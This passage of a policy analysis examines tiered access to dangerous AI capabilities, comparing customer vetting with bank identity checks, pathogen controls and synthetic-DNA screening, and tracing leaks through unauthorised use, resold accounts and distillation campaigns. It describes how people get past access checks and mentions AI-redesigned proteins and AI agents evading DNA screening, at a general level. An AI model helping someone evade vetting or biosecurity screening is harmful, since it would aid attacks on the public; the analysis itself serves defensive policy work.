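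Requiring checks for information that is now freely available burdens honest users. Wybitul estimates that only 0.85% of queries would be affected even if every question about pathogens required verification. The burden would fall heavily on microbiologists, but they would normally need to verify only once, whereas a bad filter interrupts them every day. His choice of categories is more questionable. His example for the highest level is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunology student could reasonably ask it, and neither the student nor a researcher who works only with computers is likely to have a biosafety certificate.

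A narrower top category would help. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 biology prompts, written by 15 specialists, by who should get an answer. By its classification, a model should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts, on subjects such as evading the screening of DNA orders, from all general users, with a possible exception for specially vetted biosecurity experts. Another 149, on subjects such as general methods of virus engineering, are suitable for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless or only sound risky, and a model should always answer them. A person who cheats their way into the researchers' tier still can't get the worst material, so this protects against bad vetting better than Wybitul's scheme does.

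Cybersecurity has a form of tiered access called differential access, in which developers try both to keep attackers out and to give defenders an advantage over them. For low-risk capabilities, the developer promotes the widest possible access, perhaps by publishing the model. For medium-risk capabilities, it manages access through customer checks and technical limits. For the most dangerous capabilities, it denies access by default and admits only a few selected defenders. The choice also depends on how well a defender can secure the tool and how much damage a successful attack on that defender would cause.

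These two criteria can conflict. A small hospital or water company may be critical to its community but have no security staff, so it needs help but is a poor place to keep a powerful attack tool. One answer is for somebody else to run the model and give the organization only the results. Under Anthropic's rules for outside services, a security firm's own staff must operate the model, and the client receives a finished report or corrected code. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a similar approach, in which Anthropic let business customers scan their software with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product.

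### How people can get round the checks

The simplest way round a customer check is to borrow or steal the login of someone who has passed it. OpenAI's terms forbid account sharing. Anthropic adds technical obstacles. It caps the number of users in the upper tiers and requires login methods that resist phishing. From December 15, it will stop even its lowest tier from using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to a service. These measures work much better against theft than against a willing accomplice, who can type in someone else's questions. Vetting the member organisations did not stop outsiders from using Mythos Preview without authorisation.

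Faking an affiliation is harder in these programmes than on an ordinary sign-up page, because Anthropic looks for evidence it can trace to an outside source. Asking for a year-old registration and two certified testers also forces an impostor to plan ahead and involve other people, though a state intelligence service could do both. A registered company is weak evidence by itself, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman found in *Global Shell Games* (2012). They posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. Many countries have tightened their rules since, but the provider still depends on how carefully someone else issued the document.

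That dependence makes national differences matter. The same experiment found that firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, so a country's wealth or reputation is a poor guide to the quality of its documents. Some countries also do not issue an equivalent to the professional certificates used elsewhere. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve people manually until a better system exists. Manual approval is fairer, but it is slower and easier for a persuasive impostor to pass.

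At present, providers mostly handle national differences by excluding applicants from some countries. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it limited the model to US organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government. OpenAI's academic route to GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at American universities, although institutions elsewhere can now apply under a business agreement. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and whether anyone could compel the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These security questions are sensible, but an applicant can do little about the country it works in.

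Anthropic lets independent researchers into Defense Access, where they can analyse malware and confirm vulnerabilities, but not into the tiers that allow them to write exploits. This restriction matters because some of the best people at finding flaws work alone, and a flaw is often hard to prove without an exploit. In biology, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered free and discounted subscriptions in August, but only a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution could register a laboratory for them. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described the first group in the cyber programme as tiny and named three companies that had joined by late May. Approval at the lowest tier now takes two days, so access for individuals has improved a good deal since then.

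Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help determine which defenders get the strongest tools, and that access has become a competitive advantage. A security firm that Anthropic rejects may lose business to one it approves. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. An outside body with published criteria and a proper appeals process would be fairer to competitors.

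The checks can still be useful despite these weaknesses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treats vetting as one layer of Google DeepMind's approach to misuse, alongside monitoring, and suggests restricting users who often trigger the monitors. A provider that reviews access based on how customers behave can correct some of its mistakes about why they wanted it, but only after they have started using the model.

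### Evidence from bank customer checks

Banks have run identity checks for decades, on a far larger scale than any AI company. Helton (2026) compares Anthropic's programme with theirs in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. He made the comparison after Anthropic's filters blocked his question about a configuration option in a common programming tool and the company invited him to apply for verification.

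American law requires a bank to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and to find out who owns and controls a company that wants one. The bank must also learn enough about the customer to know what activity to expect. It then monitors transactions, examines riskier customers more closely, and reports suspicious activity to the government. Checking identity is thus the first step, and banks judge a customer's purpose mainly from how the customer uses the account.

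This costs a lot and produces many false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they spent about $2.4 billion on these duties, reviewed some 16 million alerts, and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. The typical bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. These figures suggest that roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up that the bank knew about. The institute wanted lighter rules, and police can search the reports without telling the bank, so the true rate is probably higher. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports led to further investigation.

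In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize and freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably around 0.2%. This figure reflects the work of police and courts as well as banks, and it leaves out crimes that people abandoned because they couldn't move the money safely, which nobody has measured well. Even so, if more than 99% of the money is untouched after decades of mandatory checks, an AI company should not expect an identity check to stop most determined attackers.

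In some respects an AI provider is better placed than a bank to judge what its customers are doing. A provider that keeps its logs can read the work itself, while a bank has to guess what a payment was for from amounts, dates and names. The provider's upper tiers are also small enough for individual review. Anthropic can ask a testing firm for a sample report, but a bank could not ask each of its millions of customers for comparable proof of good intentions.

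In other respects, a hosted provider is in a worse position than a bank. Authorities can sometimes freeze or recover money after a bank misses a crime, but no one can recover instructions a user has already read. Laundering usually takes many transactions, each of which gives the bank another chance to notice, while one good answer may be enough for an attacker. Banks also have similar legal duties and a government office to report to, whereas AI companies write most of their own rules. A customer who fails one company's check can try another or download an open-weight model that requires no check. Helton suspects that courts may come to hold AI companies responsible for what their customers do, as the law did with banks, which could not use "willful blindness" as an excuse. That would push hosted providers towards stricter checks.

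The upper tiers more closely resemble the sale of pathogens and made-to-order DNA, where suppliers have few customers and the goods are dangerous.

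## What biosecurity access controls have achieved

Governments have controlled access to dangerous pathogens for about thirty years, and companies have screened orders for synthetic DNA for about twenty. Researchers now propose similar controls for biological AI tools and the data that goes into them. The existing controls work best when a supplier handles every transaction, and do much less to stop insiders or the spread of information that people can copy.

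### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

The American rules began after Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist who belonged to a white-supremacist group, used false letterhead in 1995 to buy plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The controls did not cover laboratories that already held a select agent and never shipped it.

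After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, a 2002 law required anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent to register with the government. The Federal Select Agent Program now covers about 60 agents, including those that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program and inspect the laboratories. The FBI checks each person who will have access for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction, and repeats the check at least every three years.

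Laboratories must maintain an inventory of the select agents they store and record who enters the rooms where they keep them. They need approval before each transfer, and the recipient must also be registered. They must report any theft, loss or release.

CDC staff reviewed the 727 such reports the agency received between 2004 and 2010. They confirmed no thefts and only one loss, of a package in transit. Most of the reports concerned possible releases inside laboratories, and 11 involved infections of laboratory workers. This is a good record on theft, but it depends on laboratories noticing what is missing. Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a correct count of vials does not prove nobody has taken a sample.

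The anthrax letters show the limits of vetting. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent them. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a verified identity, a reputable employer and a real research need for the material, and would probably have qualified for the highest tier of any AI company's access programme.

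A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history should have disqualified him from this work. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to assess the suitability of their staff and continue to monitor them. AI companies that review how approved customers behave are doing something similar. They have the advantage of being able to record every request, whereas a laboratory's entry log shows who was in the room but not what they did there.

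The program has also missed material that nobody knew it should cover. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on a government research campus in Maryland. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories for over a decade, believing it had killed the bacteria. Neither case caused any known illness. A developer that publishes a model's weights in the mistaken belief that the model lacks a dangerous ability makes the same kind of error as the Army, but the Army could ask for its samples back, while the developer cannot recall copies of the weights.

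The rules also made research more expensive. Dias and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2010) compared the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola with research spending and estimated that each paper cost two to five times as much after the new laws. However, they found no sign that the laws had discouraged research on these agents overall. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many attacks the program prevented.

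### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A select agent is a physical thing, but its genetic sequence is information that a customer can send as text to a company that makes DNA to order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates concern about DNA synthesis to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that synthesis companies could use voluntarily.

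DNA suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier investigates. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that suppliers usually accept an institutional affiliation for harmless DNA, but for a flagged order they often ask for documents about the institution and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. Suppliers therefore check the customer again with each order.

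A hosted AI service can work the same way, with a filter on each request and stricter checks for sensitive ones. DNA companies have also faced the same conflict over confidentiality, since a customer's sequence may be a trade secret. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes SecureDNA, a system that compares orders with a database of hazards without revealing the order to the database's owner or the database to the customer. The paper also reports that researchers who tested suppliers by placing real orders obtained material that screening should have stopped.

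RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways of getting more suppliers to screen: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding, and mandatory rules. The UK, the United States and the EU are each following or considering a different one.

| | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued on November 5, in full force from October 2027 | Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research | Bills in both chambers of Congress to extend screening |
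| United Kingdom | Government guidance | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | Ministers are considering a law |
| European Union | No common rule, and national rules that differ or do not exist | Depends on the country | Proposed European Biotech Act |

The new American policy requires recipients of federal funds to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

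The previous framework, from 2024, also tied screening to federal funding. But as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out, it relied mainly on suppliers to state that they complied. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening systems and test them, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Apart from limited offline use, new benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised.

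The penalties fall on the buyers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, much as OpenAI's contract terms do for institutions with special access to its biology models. The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, so it gives them no such reason.

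*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays experts' reactions, reported in *Science*, to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, though he found some of its key terms vague and worried that it would burden biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only newly sold synthesizers. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories, but don't have to.

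American DNA suppliers want wider rules partly because companies that screen orders have had to compete with others that save money by not screening. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover every company that sells to American customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the bill also provides for audits and adversarial tests. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter for mandatory screening, signed by DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The AI executives have an interest in mandatory screening because it places some of the burden of preventing biological misuse on another industry, but they are right that their own filters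 cannot prevent all such misuse.

The UK's DSIT has published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, but suppliers do not have to follow it. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported in August that ministers might amend existing law to require checks on customers and reports to the authorities. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an estimate that screening in the UK brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends heavily on a guess about how likely a rare catastrophe is, so it is weak evidence of the exact return, but it does suggest that screening costs little relative to the harm it might prevent.

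The European Commission proposed common rules in December 2025, arguing that gaps and differences between national rules create a biosecurity risk. The proposal lists synthetic sequences that would be controlled and traced. An EU advisory committee, the EESC (2026), wants to go further and license the people who may receive them, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions* reports that health ministers did not hold their first debate on the regulation until June 2026.

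*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. But partial coverage leaves a serious gap, because a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers. Even then, almost one in five might not, so it also calls for policies and public disclosures that leave buyers unsure which suppliers are lax.

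### How suppliers patched a weakness

Even a careful supplier's screening software can also miss hazards, because most of it looks for similarity to known ones, and a protein can keep its function when its sequence changes. AI design tools are good at finding such changes. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that these tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that suppliers' software often missed.

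Wittmann and colleagues used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening systems. The systems recognised the natural proteins almost perfectly but did not reliably detect the redesigned ones. The researchers reported this confidentially to the software developers, synthesis companies and government officials, and worked with them on a fix before publishing. After the update, the systems detected on average about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to keep their harmful function.

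About 3% of those variants still got through. The researchers made none of the proteins in a laboratory, so they relied on computer predictions to judge which ones would work. Some of the missed variants might be harmless, and some they considered unlikely to work might be dangerous. The test also covered only proteins like the ones the team chose to redesign. Chan and colleagues note the researchers' warning that progress in protein design will soon require stronger screening tools.

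The design tools were open, so nobody could patch or withdraw every copy. The repair worked because the researchers changed the screening software instead, and every later order placed with a supplier that installed the update had to pass the improved check. Suppliers that did not install it got no benefit, just as people who keep an old copy of an open model do not benefit from a safer new version. But approved suppliers have a reason to update, because their software can be tested and their approval withdrawn.

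The researchers also had to publish enough for other scientists to check their work without giving attackers a guide to the weakness. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, arranged tiered access to the sensitive data and tools. This is slower than open publication and makes independent criticism harder, but it seems justified here because the details would help an attacker most while some suppliers were still running old software.

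### Managed access to biological AI tools

Biological AI tools work with proteins and genomes rather than ordinary text. Many have no mechanism for recognizing or refusing harmful requests, so an attacker has no refusal training to remove. Chan and colleagues conclude that external controls must provide most of the protection, and that access controls are the most important of these.

Carter and Butchello set out such controls for NTI in January 2026. Their framework combines a tool's risk with how its developer provides it. Developers judge the risk by how someone could misuse the tool, whether it uses new experimental data, whether it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, and how widely its abilities generalise.

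| Risk level and example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Very low: a tool that predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low: a general protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium: a tool that designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
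| High: a model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

A developer might check an email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution to establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate. If users also need a reason for access, the developer would confirm their identity through a video call or an official document and look for publications or other evidence of scientific work. For the strictest check, the developer would ask for project plans and perhaps a grant document, or contact someone else at the institution. DNA suppliers already require more than this for their riskiest orders. Carter and Butchello accept the difference because a tool produces only a design, which someone must still make.

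Carter and Butchello judge that, for every tool above the lowest risk level, a developer who hosts the tool can apply a check one step weaker than it would need before handing over the full model. This is a rare attempt to specify how much vetting hosting can replace, but it is based on interviews and a workshop. No data yet show that a hosted tool with weaker checks is as safe as a downloadable one with stronger checks.

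Carter and Butchello's rule for the full model is also less secure than it looks. At the medium and high levels, the licence would forbid users to share the model. That can deter an honest laboratory, but once a student has put the file online, the licence can't undo the leak. They also mention letting users work with the weights on protected computers that prevent downloads. This seems clearly better for the highest-risk tools, because outsiders can still examine the model and the developer doesn't have to keep trusting every recipient.

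Hosting can also help users, because many biologists lack the computers or technical skill to run a large model themselves. Google DeepMind offers AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, to anyone through a hosted service but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. Developers can also offer hosted fine-tuning, although Carter and Butchello say they should monitor it so that it does not introduce new risks.

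Most developers of biological AI tools have apparently not based their decisions about openness on risk. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Its reviewers examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. They also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

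Money and academic incentives explain part of this. A hosted service needs computers, legal agreements and staff to check users, and a small university laboratory may have none of them once a grant ends. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by an academic at the University of Virginia, adds that promotion committees reward published code and open weights but rarely credit a managed release. Many journals also require researchers to share their data and tools. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for hosting, which would remove the cost but leave the career incentive unchanged.

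Vetting can also exclude legitimate scientists. Checks based on publications and well-known institutions favour established scientists over those at new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in poorer countries. One person interviewed for the NTI framework pointed out that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves, in case their research interests make them a target for intimidation or funding cuts. The framework therefore allows reasonable explanations in place of standard documents, which is fairer but relies on reviewers' good judgement.

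### Controls on pathogen data

A developer could also restrict the data that gives a biological model its dangerous abilities. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 adds data on how animal viruses change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection.

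Level 3 covers data on what makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms. Level 1 would require managed access, level 2 accredited identity, level 3 approval of the user's intended use, and level 4 screening in advance. Providers would keep logs from level 1 upwards and watch for unusual activity, such as a sudden bulk download.

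To use data at the upper two levels, researchers would send their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computer that holds the data and releases only checked results. Health researchers in England already use one, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues would extend this structured access to models trained on the most hazardous data by stopping users from taking the weights away.

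Models trained without certain viral data perform worse on tasks involving those viruses, and later training on such data can restore some of the ability. If the proposal keeps the data from attackers, it is harder for them to make an open model dangerous by fine-tuning it. This helps when fine-tuning has to add knowledge, but it does nothing about knowledge the model already has, which is the usual problem after someone trains away a large language model's refusals.

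The levels would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can recall sequences already in public databases. Restricting new data may not be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues most want to protect laboratory measurements, but they acknowledge that some models need only sequences to predict how well a virus will spread. If models can generalise well from public sequences, the levels would need revision. The controls would also lapse during a serious outbreak, when rapid sharing could save many lives.

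Bloomfield and colleagues also draw lessons from how the government has regulated research. The National Institutes of Health sometimes takes months to decide who may use genetic data, and scientists find it hard to appeal its decisions. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would be independent of the agencies that fund research and would write objective rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Its rules would apply to private laboratories as well as government-funded ones. AI access programmes could adopt most of these measures now, which would address some of the complaints about companies admitting and rejecting customers at their own discretion.

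### Samples, sequences and weights

Which of these lessons apply to an AI model depends on whether anyone still stands between the user and the thing they want.

| | Does a supplier handle each use? | Can a holder make copies? | Can the supplier stop later use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen sample | Each transfer, but not each experiment | Yes, in a suitable laboratory | Partly, since officials can inspect and seize known stocks |
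| Synthetic DNA | Each order | Yes, in a suitable laboratory | Future orders only |
| Hosted model | Each request | Not without theft or imitation | Yes |
| Published sequence data | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No |
| Published weights | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No |

The hosted model is the easiest of the five to control. Its provider sees each request, whereas the government sees only transfers of a select agent, and a DNA supplier loses control of the product on delivery. Many biosecurity practices therefore work well for hosting: stricter checks for more dangerous requests, long-lasting records, outside testing, and confidential reports of weaknesses. Hosting is also open to some of the same failures, especially approved insiders who misuse their access and suppliers who do not check.

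Published weights resemble published sequence data. Registering the first person to download a file does not control later copies, and an inventory is useless when anyone can duplicate the file. The comparison is imperfect because a sequence is of little use without a laboratory, while a model can give instructions or write working malware on a suitable computer. Public weights can therefore be more dangerous than a public sequence, although a very large model may still need hardware that few individuals own.

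Pathogen sequences have been public for decades. Biosecurity experts could not make them secret again, so they put a control on the next step, synthesis, which turns a sequence into a physical molecule. Chan and colleagues regard synthesis as a natural place for a safeguard because every digital design has to pass through it, whichever tool produced the design.

### Screening when the model is open

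A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which AI model the customer used, if any. It can do so as easily when the customer fine-tuned an open model as when they tricked a hosted one. This protection remains after a model's weights are public, when the developer can no longer filter or log its use or withdraw it.

A simple calculation shows how it affects the value of hosting. Let a be the share of malicious projects that a model's provider would stop, and s the share of the rest that DNA screening would stop. If the two controls fail independently, then

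share that gets past both = (1 − a)(1 − s)

With open weights a is zero, so the share is 1 − s. The reduction that hosting provides is therefore a(1 − s).

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider hosting a model stops 90% of malicious projects. If screening stops half of the projects that reach it, hosting reduces the number that succeed from 50 in 100 to 5. If screening stops 90%, hosting reduces the number from 10 to 1. Hosting cuts the risk to a tenth in both cases, but it prevents 45 successes in the first and only 9 in the second. Better screening makes open release of a biological model less dangerous and so reduces the safety that hosting adds, but hosting still adds some unless screening is close to perfect.

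The two controls may not be independent, because AI can help people get past screening. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent tested on the ABC-Bench benchmark beat the median human expert at tasks that included evading screening. A hosted provider can refuse such help, but an open model cannot be made to refuse reliably, which would lower s as well as a. NTI therefore wants the law to authorise NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. Chan and colleagues recommend that suppliers share information about suspicious orders, because each sees only its own.

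Laboratory work is another barrier, though experts disagree about how strong it is. In a randomised study of 153 people, discussed by Chan and colleagues, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete tasks related to producing a virus. Another study found that novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but all its tasks were done on a computer. According to a later analysis, studies of this kind understate the danger because newer models can explain more of the practical work. If that is right, suppliers will have to catch more people because the difficulty of laboratory work will stop fewer of them.

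Even good screening covers only some routes to harm. Gronvall notes that people can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch, and she also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Screening has no close equivalent in cybersecurity, because a program that exploits a software flaw is ready to use once the model has written it, and there is no supplier to check an order. The nearest later safeguard is a patch, which every organisation that runs the software has to install for itself.

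## How access and capability leak from hosted models

A provider can filter, patch and withdraw a hosted model only while people have to go through the provider to use it. People can get around these controls by using the model without permission, training their own model on its answers, or stealing its weights. The provider can cut off any unauthorised use it finds, but it cannot take back copied abilities or stolen weights.

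### Unauthorised use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model through a vendor since the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* separates what Anthropic confirmed from what Bloomberg found.

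Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor. The other details come from Bloomberg, whose reporters received screenshots and a live demonstration. They reported that the group used the model regularly, out of curiosity and not for cyberattacks.

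*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access on April 23. The known consequences are mild. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the period up to August, reports no malicious cyber activity on any Mythos model. Anthropic's wording in April suggests that the company learned of the access from reporters, two weeks after it began. Requests through an approved vendor probably look much like approved use.

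David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If each of n people independently has a chance p of letting an outsider in, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 2,000 people and a chance of 1 in 1,000 each, this comes to 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but he offered no evidence for that.

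Most unauthorised use involves ordinary models. In one case described by Anthropic, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but a House committee found vendors openly reselling accounts on the shopping site Taobao, where top listings showed 50,000 transactions (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*).

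All these requests still pass through Anthropic's servers, so its filters and logs work, but controls that depend on knowing who the customer is fail. Someone who borrows a trusted account also gets any looser filters that account has, so a leak from an upper tier is worse than one from a public service.

### How distillation copies an ability

A developer distils a hosted model (the "teacher") by sending it many prompts and training another model (the "student") on its answers. In the original form of the technique, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of a hosted model never see those probabilities. They get only text, so the training is ordinary fine-tuning on examples that the teacher generated.

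The reasoning a model writes before it answers is the most valuable text for training a student model. Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the second scored 71.8%. Providers therefore have good reason to hide the full reasoning, but a student can still learn a lot from summaries.

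Distillation is also a normal way to build models. Developers distil their own large models into ones that are cheaper to run, and the Alpaca dataset from the 2023 fine-tuning experiment consisted of answers from an OpenAI model. The dispute is about companies that use false accounts to distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

### The campaigns against Claude

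In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts sent similar prompts aimed at the same few skills.

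The companies usually went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and published counts for five of them.

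| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some exchanges began as customers' requests rather than as prompts written for distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and kept exchanges for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance video of a single person. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts from data vendors. A provider cannot block that sale, because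 the exchanges have already taken place.

Anthropic traced these campaigns using its own records, such as request metadata and payment details, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions but wants CAISI or another independent body to be able to verify such claims first.

### The government response and the Kimi K3 allegation

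In a White House memorandum on April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, to distil American models. Defense One (2026) noted that the memorandum named no companies. The administration promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and develop best practices, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

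The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would go further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the government would have 180 days to identify the attackers, would publish a list of them, and could impose sanctions. The article also notes that industry groups worry about the compliance burden on cloud companies.

On July 22, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, a large open-weight model released the week before, and had built an internal platform to avoid detection. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not comment and that the Chinese embassy called the claims "entirely unfounded".

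The timing makes the accusation hard to accept as stated. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, pointed out that Fable had been publicly available only since July 1, which left about two weeks to collect the data, train a model and release it. Fable's earlier release in June adds only three days. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale, but says the campaigns targeted Opus-class models. The attempt on Fable described in the report was by Z.ai. Unless the government has unpublished evidence to the contrary, Moonshot may well have distilled Claude for K3 without using Fable as the main teacher.

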